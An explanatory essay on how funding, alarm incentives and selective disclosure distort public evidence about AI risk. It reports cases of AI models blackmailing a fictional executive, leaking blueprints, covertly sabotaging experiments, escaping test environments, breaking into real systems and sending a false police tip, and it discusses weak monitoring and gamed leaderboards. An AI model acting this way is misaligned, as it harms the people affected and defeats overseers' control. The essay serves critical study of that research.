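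An outsider who saw only the funded papers would find the same 20% in both columns. When funders select which researchers to support, no one changes a method or an opinion, and every researcher could truthfully say that the money had no effect on their work. The published evidence still becomes more reassuring. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call this industrial selection.

The last row suggests the simplest way to separate the two explanations, which is to compare what the same people published before and after they received the money. This comparison is imperfect because a company may choose to fund researchers whose views are already shifting in its favor. A better one is between applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one, because the two groups should have been similar beforehand. If their conclusions later diverge, the money probably caused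 it. The best evidence would come from a funder that chose among good applicants by lottery.

Rejected proposals would show whether a company selected research by turning down the year-long studies, as the tobacco lawyers would have done. But companies and charities rarely publish rejected proposals, and none of the studies of AI and social media research had them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found long relationships between companies and a small group of scientists. The companies may have kept returning to people they found agreeable, or the scientists may have absorbed the companies' outlook over the years. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that scientists absorb this outlook without anyone noticing.

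### How far to discount a funded finding

People often dismiss a finding because of who funded it, especially when they dislike the funder. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google, which says its own grants aren't meant to influence policy, questioned a campaign group's critical research because the rival software company Oracle had funded the group.

Ignoring a company-funded finding discards information. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is safe. An independent researcher would call it safe 60% of the time if it was safe and 20% of the time if it wasn't. A researcher funded by the company would call it safe 90% of the time if it was safe and 70% of the time if it wasn't.

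| Finding | Independent researcher | Researcher with the company's money |
|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot is safe" | 75% likely to be safe | 56% likely to be safe |
| "The chatbot is harmful" | 67% likely to be harmful | 75% likely to be harmful |

If the company's researcher finds that the chatbot is safe, that is only weak evidence, but a finding of harm is stronger evidence than it would be from the independent researcher, because someone inclined to be generous probably saw something serious. Similarly, RAND's reassuring result about biological weapons deserved more attention because a funder worried about those weapons had given RAND so much money. This reasoning assumes that the researcher would publish either result, which a contract or the hope of another grant might prevent.

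## Incentives to publish alarming findings

Most of the incentives described so far make published research more reassuring. But some people and organisations benefit from alarming findings, and critics accuse them of exaggerating the danger.

### Who gains from alarm

A developer that reports disturbing behaviour by its own model can seem both powerful and responsible. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* quotes Andrew Deck of the Nieman Journalism Lab, who noted that some critics dismissed Anthropic's safety disclosures as "spin" meant to make its newest model look more capable and the company look safer than OpenAI. A similar charge is that companies advertise a model by calling it too dangerous to release, but Anthropic's model is on sale.

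An AI company can benefit from alarming findings if they lead to rules that cost its rivals more than they cost the company. Safety groups need grants, and philanthropic funders who worry about AI are more likely to pay for work on a danger that somebody has just demonstrated. News outlets attract readers by reporting alarming findings. Journals like striking results, but they have played little part so far. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on deceptive behaviour by AI models and could not find formal peer review for any of the main studies. Many researchers had instead posted their results on blogs or social media.

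Alarm has costs as well, as Anthropic found when it reported Claude Opus 4's blackmail, so it isn't obvious that a developer gains overall.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of its regulators. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, used the term to accuse Anthropic of wanting more regulation. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

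Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes the supposed strategy as frightening the government into adopting strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, so that start-ups and open models disappear.

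Yann LeCun made a similar accusation after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to get rules that would shut out open-source competitors.

A week after the original post, Amodei (2025) answered Sacks in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The bill exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

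The exemption is a good answer to the concern about small companies, because a company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to ask for it. The point about customers is weaker, because start-ups that build products on Claude are customers but those that train their own models are rivals. Neither point answers LeCun's criticism, since Meta, a leading publisher of open weights, earns far more than $500 million. Anthropic could also comply with the bill easily because it already had a public safety policy, but OpenAI had one too, so the bill gave Anthropic little advantage over its main competitor.

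The accusers had their own interests. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, and LeCun worked for Meta. If a motive were enough to discredit a claim, we would have to ignore both sides.

### The blackmail experiment

Sacks later singled out Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study that followed up the blackmail result from Claude Opus 4's system card by testing 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that monitored email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down that afternoon. Alex could accept the shutdown or threaten to expose the affair.

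The researchers varied whether a newer system was about to replace Alex and whether Alex's goal conflicted with the company's. In the versions without a threat of replacement, the emails made clear that Alex would keep its place. To create the conflict, the researchers told Alex to serve American interests while the company was turning to a more global strategy. In a second scenario, a competitor asked Alex for confidential defence blueprints. The table gives the results for six of the models, with each rate calculated from 100 runs.

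| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaked blueprints, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When there was neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run, by Llama 4 Maverick, leaked the blueprints. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

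In another 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic suggested that its experiments might therefore underestimate the problem. But the behaviour also depended heavily on the prompt. Even if Claude had blackmailed Kyle in all of the 13.8% of runs where it gave no verdict, its overall rate would have been about 30%, far below its rate when it wasn't asked to consider whether it was in a test.

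Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. Its researchers had deliberately closed off Alex's other options, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the board was out of reach. They also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because it seems too important to the story to ignore. In another version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", Alex could let Kyle die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most of the models tested did so at least some of the time.

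The study was also useful to Anthropic because it showed that behaviour which had embarrassed the company was common in rivals' models, and because it ended with a job advertisement.

### From experiment to headline

Fortune (2025) reported the blackmail rates and included Anthropic's warning about the contrived emergency. Other accounts were less careful. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, notes headlines about the original result that said the model "will scheme". The Jerusalem Post reported misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios", but the 96% was the share of runs within one scenario.

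Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, as saying that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". But the researchers had given the models access to the emails from the start.

Sacks was misleading in the other direction on the same channel in April 2026. He called the study irresponsible and said its creators had changed the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result". He also said blackmail was the only logical outcome in the scenario. But Alex could also accept its replacement, and GPT-4o did not blackmail anyone in 85 of 100 runs.

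*Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes the study's lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, as saying he went through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude. Lynch added that he was shocked when the same prompts worked on other companies' models.

If researchers try hundreds of prompts once each and report the worst result, they may be reporting a fluke. Anthropic ran its final prompts 100 times per model, so chance can't explain a rate of 96%. But because the team searched for so long, the figure describes Claude under some of the worst conditions they could find, not in ordinary use. The results for other companies' models are more impressive because nobody had tuned the prompts to them, although a story with one obvious dramatic ending might push any language model towards it.

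### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute made a more careful criticism. They compared research on scheming, in which an AI model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took it as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with another chimpanzee, Nim, but after recording Nim's sessions and analysing every sign, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

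After Terrace published, funders abandoned the field. This is an extreme example of why researchers who depend on grants may prefer exciting results.

Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on scheming relied too much on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model.

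Critics found that many studies lacked a hypothesis or a suitable comparison. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The researchers treated this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could just as well show that models follow instructions.

Researchers also had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. If someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better, nobody worries when the model wavers between them. Summerfield and colleagues argued that some frightening experiments have the same structure but involve shutdown instead of dessert. They thought the blackmail scenario encouraged unethical behaviour and revealed little about how often a model would behave that way elsewhere.

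Their last criticism was that words such as "willing" and "pretending" imply that a model has beliefs and desires. A model that behaves deceptively may only be playing a role.

They thought most safety researchers were sincerely worried, and that this worry could itself lead a close-knit group to over-interpret what it saw. Unlike Sacks, they did not accuse anyone of using fear for commercial advantage. Their own institute tests models for dangerous behaviour, so they had little to gain by making such research look weak.

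### Replies to the criticism

The complaint about missing comparisons applies less to the blackmail study than to some others. Its control versions show that the threat and the goal conflict caused the behaviour, but not whether the models were protecting themselves or following story cues, because removing the threat also removes most of the plot. A version with the same structure but harmless stakes, such as the choice of dessert, would help separate these explanations.

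Another reply is that the study was a deliberate search for failures. Anthropic concluded that safety training did not reliably prevent such behaviour, and one contrived example is enough to support that conclusion, however many prompts the researchers tried first. But the search matters a great deal if someone uses the result to estimate how often models will blackmail people.

Deception is also hard to describe without mentioning beliefs, since a deceiver has to know that what it says is false. Summerfield and colleagues accept language about beliefs when an experiment supports it. Their comparison of a model with an actor is limited because an actor playing a gangster harms nobody, while an AI agent that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account sends a real threat. Whether the model is playing a role matters mostly for predicting what it will do in a different situation.

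### What happened outside the laboratory

Neither side could settle that question with invented scenarios, so in *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for real cases. They collected posts on X in which people shared screenshots or links showing what an AI system had done, and had a language model score each post out of nine for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, they found 698 separate incidents that scored at least five. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that seemed to report such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold.

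About three-quarters of the incidents received the lowest qualifying score, and none received nine. Some of the screenshots may be fake. The increase may also partly reflect the growing use of AI agents, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the incidents with the number of posts, not the number of agents in use.

The highest-scoring incident began when an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. A maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which had not been designed to produce this behaviour.

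When Sacks said on television that nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild", an agent had already tried to get its way by damaging the reputation of someone who had blocked it. Sacks was right if he meant blackmail in the strict sense, because the agent did not threaten to reveal a secret, but what it did was close to what Anthropic had warned about. By the end of July, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face. It is therefore no longer plausible that harmful behaviour of this general kind appears only when researchers script it. The incidents do not show that the 96% rate applies to ordinary use, and they support the critics' demand for better evidence about how often such behaviour happens.

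### Checks that work whatever the motive

A wish to alarm people can influence which scenarios researchers build, which results they emphasise and the words they use, but not what happens when someone else runs the same test. Anthropic published its code, so a sceptic can run the original prompts on the original models without first deciding whether to trust the company.

Running the prompts on newer models does not replicate the original experiment. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports an attempt to recreate the blackmail and espionage scenarios. The models refused or hedged instead of doing harm, and the paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Training may have improved the models, but they may also have learned to recognise a famous test, so reassuring results need the same checks as alarming ones. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from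 a later version of these tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often stated that it was being tested.

Shared transcripts let outsiders check whether a researcher prompted a model's alarming behaviour or a summary exaggerated it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) published all their transcripts for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, a model worked as a research agent at an AI company and objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one, while ten other models never did.

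Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic, and a Google model had the worst result, which might make a reader suspect bias. Google can read the transcripts and dispute them. Lynch and colleagues also warned that they had adjusted the scenario to particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models might fail in scenarios the team hadn't found. The samples are also small. A model that sabotages nothing in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence.

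Anthropic's blackmail study did not measure how often situations like its scenario arise in real use. Suppose AI agents handle a billion email tasks a year, and a model blackmails someone in 96% of the tasks that closely resemble the scenario. If one task in ten million resembles it that closely, we should expect 96 blackmail attempts a year. If one in 100,000 does, we should expect 9,600.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* suggests measuring how strongly a prompt encourages a model to act on its own, so that researchers can compare invented prompts with those that businesses use. Developers could make that comparison with their own customers' prompts, but most outside researchers don't have access to them.

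## How selective disclosure distorts the evidence on AI risk

Outsiders judge how dangerous AI is mostly from the tests, papers and incident reports that reach them. Disclosure is selective when a finding's chance of becoming public depends on what it says. It can distort the public evidence in four ways:

- Direction. Findings that point one way are more likely to appear than findings that point the other way, so readers get the proportions wrong.
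- Topic. Researchers publish a lot about some dangers and little about others, and readers may take a subject they never hear about for a safe one.
- Severity. A finding appears, but in a milder or more dramatic form than the evidence supports.
- Timing. A finding appears after people have already made decisions that it would have changed.

All four distortions can make AI look either safer or more dangerous than it is. For example, a company understates severity when it plays down a failed test, and a newspaper overstates it when it reports a 96% blackmail rate without mentioning how contrived the scenario was.

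### Counting the missing studies

Suppose researchers complete 100 studies of chatbot safety, and 40 have results unfavourable to the chatbots' makers. Favourable studies have a 90% chance of being made public, and unfavourable ones have a 30% chance.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed studies | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Studies that appear | 54 | 12 | 18% |

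Readers would think that fewer than one study in five went badly, when the true figure is two in five. This can happen even if every study is accurate and carefully done. Reading more studies wouldn't help, because with 1,000 studies and the same publication rates, readers would still see 18% go badly and be more confident in the wrong figure.

The size of the error depends only on how the two publication rates compare:

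published odds = true odds × (chance that an unfavourable study appears ÷ chance that a favourable study appears)

In the example, the true odds of a study being unfavourable are 40 to 60, and an unfavourable study is a third as likely to appear, so the published odds are 12 to 54, or a share of 18%. A reader who knew the two publication rates could calculate the true odds. Without them, a reader can infer very little from the published share. The true share could be 18% if both kinds of study are equally likely to appear, or 69% if unfavourable ones are a tenth as likely.

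News coverage can have the opposite effect. If journalists cover 60% of the published unfavourable studies and 10% of the favourable ones, about 57% of the studies in the news will be unfavourable. Journal readers would then underestimate the problem, and people who read only newspapers would overestimate it.

### Antidepressant trials

To measure this effect, researchers need a full list of studies, including unpublished ones. They have one for antidepressants because companies that want to sell a drug in the United States register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and send it the results.

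In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what medical journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of those, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that companies left 23 of the 74 trials unpublished. That means 22 of the 36 trials that the FDA had not considered positive were missing from the journals. Turner and colleagues thought that the journal articles made 11 of the other 14 look positive.

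A doctor who read the journals would therefore have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's records. The unpublished trials account for about half of the difference, because 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have been positive if every article had agreed with the FDA. The rest of the difference came from articles that presented results more favourably than the FDA had judged them.

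The drugs also looked stronger than they were. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that their effect was, on average, 32% larger in the published trials than in all the trials the companies had submitted. Even fluoxetine (Prozac), whose trials were all published, had a 10% smaller effect in the FDA's data than in the journals, apparently because some articles reported only selected analyses.

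Companies can also publish a bad result where few people will notice it. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that only nine of the 74 trials were completely missing from the literature. Another 23 appeared only in articles that pooled several trials, and few of these articles examined whether the drug had worked better than a placebo. One trial appeared in 44 of them. An AI developer could similarly report only a model's average score across 20 safety tests when the model had failed one of them badly.

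*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that reporting was less selective for newer antidepressants than for older ones, but still selective. Nobody has a list of both published and unpublished AI studies, so nobody knows whether AI research is reported more or less selectively than antidepressant trials.

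### Silence as bad news

Some economists have argued that selective disclosure should correct itself. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news, almost every seller will choose to disclose.

Suppose 100 AI companies have each tested their model's safety, and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A company can publish its score or keep quiet, but it can't publish a false one. Customers pay more for a model they expect to be safer. If they assumed that a silent company was average, with a score of 50, every company above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then realise that the silent companies all scored below 50, and would expect them to score about 25. So companies between 25 and 50 would publish too. This continues until every company except the worst has a reason to publish.

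The argument holds only if customers know that each company has a score, publishing scores costs nothing, companies cannot publish false ones, and customers are suspicious enough to punish companies that don't publish. If all this were true of AI, governments would have little need to require disclosure.

### Silence with an innocent explanation

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can withhold bad results when outsiders aren't sure they have anything to disclose. Suppose some of the 100 companies never ran the safety test, and customers can't tell which ones. A company will then keep quiet if its score is lower than customers expect from a silent company, because they may think it never ran the test. The table shows the resulting equilibrium, assuming that the untested models are as safe as the others on average.

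| Untested companies, out of 100 | Tested companies hide scores below | Tested companies that hide their score | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 90% |
| 4 | 17 | 16 | 80% |
| 25 | 33 | 25 | 50% |

In the last row, the 25 untested companies would score 50 on average if they ran the test, and the 25 that hide their scores average about 17. Customers therefore expect a score of 33 from a silent company, so a company that has run the test does better by publishing only if it scored more than 33.

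When one company has a good excuse for staying silent, nine others can stay silent too. Customers' expectation of 33 is correct for the silent companies as a group. But because customers can't tell which of these companies have safe models, they judge the safe models too harshly and the dangerous ones too leniently.

AI developers can have a legitimate reason to withhold a safety result. Suppose one company finds that a trick makes its chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent, and withholds the test because other people could use the trick. A second company finds that its chatbot encourages users' eating disorders, and withholds that test to protect its brand. Both say they withhold some safety results for security reasons, and outsiders can't check whether the second company is telling the truth. Because some companies do withhold results to prevent harm, others can plausibly claim the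 same reason when they are protecting their reputations.

Harm-based reasons for silence give companies only limited cover, because they are more likely to apply when a finding is alarming. If the 25 companies with an innocent reason for silence had an average score of 20 instead of 50, customers would assume a lower score when a company said nothing, and the other companies would hide only scores below about 16. A company with a mediocre result would rather publish it than let people suspect that it had found something as dangerous as a nerve agent. But companies face this pressure only if outsiders know that they ran the test. Outsiders often don't know, and a company can also avoid having a bad result to hide by never running the test.

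### Selected scores on Chatbot Arena

One of the clearest examples of selective disclosure in AI involves a test of quality rather than safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by a score based on these votes and the strength of each model's opponents. Developers care about the ranking because journalists and customers care about it.

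*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site had an undisclosed policy of letting a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

If a developer tests several versions of a model and reports only the best score, that score will tend to be too high even if the versions are identical, because votes vary by chance. If the scores of ten identical models each have a typical random error of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Part of such a gain can be real, because a developer that tries ten different versions may find one that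 people prefer. But even a real gain is misleading if customers then get a different model. According to *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for chat, that differed substantially from the model it released.

Several members of Singh's team worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. Cohere began the study after noticing that its models appeared less often than its rivals'. The team disclosed this, and said the site's organisers might have created the problem unintentionally through a series of concessions to large developers.

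Exposure doesn't seem to have made researchers abandon such rankings. *The Trust Paradox* reports interviews with eight researchers about how they use them. Seven recognised that developers can train a model to do well on a fixed test, and one brought up the Llama 4 affair. All eight still preferred rankings based on human votes, the kind Meta had exploited. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that developers often go unpunished for withholding results because even suspicious readers keep using the selected scores when they have nothing better.

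An inflated score makes a model look better to customers, but it can also make the model seem more dangerous to people who fear that criminals will use it, because they pay attention to how capable models are. Whether the score makes AI look better or worse therefore depends on the question being asked.

### Incidents that become public late

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included models escaping from test environments, getting around safeguards and hijacking websites. Many were not yet public, and Mills's anonymous sources said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

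This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes failed attempts and some tests in which researchers were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents caused no known harm in the real world. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but the runs were part of adversarial experiments in which it couldn't complete the task any other way.

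According to Mills's sources, companies also run their models hundreds of thousands of times or more in testing. Twenty thousand incidents would be 4% of 500,000 runs but 0.2% of ten million. Readers can't calculate an incident rate unless they know the number of runs, and they can't apply that rate to ordinary use unless they know how many of the runs were adversarial.

But the incidents were not trivial. OpenAI said it was pausing the training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, which a company would be unlikely to do over harmless test results. Outsiders had reason to think such behaviour was much rarer than it was until 26 September, after which anyone who read only the headline might have thought it was much more harmful than it was.

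A company may disclose an incident late because it hadn't found it earlier, not because it withheld it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It announced them on 30 July. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic realised that the search had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth case from January. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

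Anthropic did not disclose the January incident for seven months because it didn't know about it. This is the situation Dye described, except that a company can influence how much it knows. Anthropic found the incident because it was preparing to show its records to someone else.

The delay may have affected an outside assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned behaviour was very low but not negligible. METR said its confidence was based partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. Nobody knew at the time that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January. METR's remark about public use was still accurate, because the break-in happened during a test in which the model lacked its usual safeguards and was told it was in a simulation. But METR had already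 noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed and suspected there was more, so the January incident would have been useful evidence.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic didn't find out for more than two months (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, but less than three weeks after Anthropic found out. The police had marked the tip as spam. They called the delay "unacceptable", Fortune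 reported that month.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company sorted the incidents into four categories, including "submitting a sensitive form on a real website", and judged their impact minimal. It left out the organisations' names and some details because the organisations had asked it to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified every government agency involved.

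These are good reasons, and an organisation with a weak website has an interest in staying anonymous. But the category description, though accurate, would hardly make anyone think of a murder investigation. In this case the police published their own account the same day, so readers could compare the two. For the organisations that stayed anonymous, outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic's judgement that the impact was minimal.

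Sometimes a company publishes a finding that gets little attention. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. For eleven months, until April 2026, it did not run them on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company disclosed this in August in its Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers of its models. Most news coverage led instead with the report's change in the estimated risk from misalignment, which Anthropic had raised from "very low" to "low".

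While the classifiers were off, Anthropic would have had a safety reason to keep quiet, since a malicious contractor could have learned from an announcement that nothing would block misuse. That reason mostly disappeared in April. The remaining delay may just reflect the schedule of the reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

### What METR saw and the public did not

METR has read internal versions of Anthropic's risk reports, so it can compare what the company knew with what it published. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do more damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards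 and alignment training. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. This matters more as models improve, because people could no longer rely on limited ability to protect them from a much more capable model, though good monitoring might still catch it.

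Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments. A company that only wanted to hide its weaknesses would probably have used that right.

Anthropic redacted far more of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

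That reason could be to prevent harm, because faster progress elsewhere might worsen a dangerous race. It could equally be commercial, because the other developers are Anthropic's competitors. Either reason may well justify protecting the evidence, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic also removed something that was merely embarrassing.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report were worded differently. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which supports the public wording, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the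 company's leading indicators.

The public sentence was defensible but misleading. A reader told that something is not yet twice as fast might imagine anything from 1.2 to 1.9 times, and would not learn that the company thought the true figure might be above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

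Withholding models can hide a trend as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old speed. With Anthropic's internal models included, progress is estimated at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR's estimate was about two times, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Leaving the most recent models off the graph was enough to make the public picture wrong, without Anthropic altering any result.

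Some public versions are more complete. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

### Which risks the public evidence understates

Some people think companies hide the danger of AI, and others think companies exaggerate it. Both groups can find support in these cases, partly because they have different risks in mind.

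| Risk | Likely error in the public evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeding up AI research | Understates the risk | The best evidence comes from unreleased models and internal records |
| Misaligned behaviour | Understates incidents inside companies but overstates rates in ordinary use | Incidents surface late, and contrived tests get the headlines |
| Hacking | Fairly accurate about what models can do, less so about what they have done | Outside testers publish results on ability, but companies hold the incident records |
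| Biological weapons | Could be wrong in either direction | Secrecy protects dangerous details and also makes safety claims hard to check |
| Everyday harm, such as bad advice or lost jobs | Probably understates the risk | These findings embarrass a developer without making its models look impressive |

The evidence that selective disclosure understates risk is strongest for AI research, because METR saw both the public and the private material and the private material was more alarming. The evidence is weakest for everyday harm. Accounts of companies blocking or softening papers suggest that this harm is understated too, but they come mostly from former employees and leaked messages. University researchers can supply some of the missing evidence, because anyone can test a chatbot that is on the market.

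Misalignment is the most confusing case because readers may exaggerate one danger and be unaware of another, and these errors don't cancel out. A reader who has heard of a 96% blackmail rate may expect an AI office assistant to turn on its owner, which is very unlikely. The same reader may never have heard that a test model broke into a real company's system.

After reading the private evidence, METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings. The withheld material weakened the reasons for those ratings and made some dangers look closer, but it didn't show that the company had rated a high risk as low. The evidence from Anthropic gives the public more reason to distrust companies' accounts of their safeguards and rate of progress than to suspect them of concealing an imminent catastrophe. Other companies have allowed less of this kind of inspection, though, and a company with more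 damaging information to hide would have more reason to refuse it.

### Whether to wait for evidence

If some of the evidence is missing, governments must decide how much proof to demand before they regulate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is irreplaceable, but argues that too high a standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect certain risks. It compares calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when industries used similar language to play down the urgency of the problem and delay regulation. It argues that regulators should first make it easier to identify and study the risks. It lists 15 goals for doing so, and finds that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more.

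Selective disclosure makes a lack of public evidence of AI risk less reassuring, because evidence may exist without becoming public. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a popular kind of model has a serious flaw. If companies disclosed everything, the regulator would have an 80% chance of hearing about a real flaw within a year, so a year without bad news should lower the estimate to 8%. If selective disclosure reduces that chance to 20%, a year without bad news should lower the estimate only to 26%.

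A government that acts only on evidence companies hold also gives them a reason not to produce any. A company that looks hard for problems may bring regulation on itself, but if it doesn't look, it can truthfully say it has found nothing.

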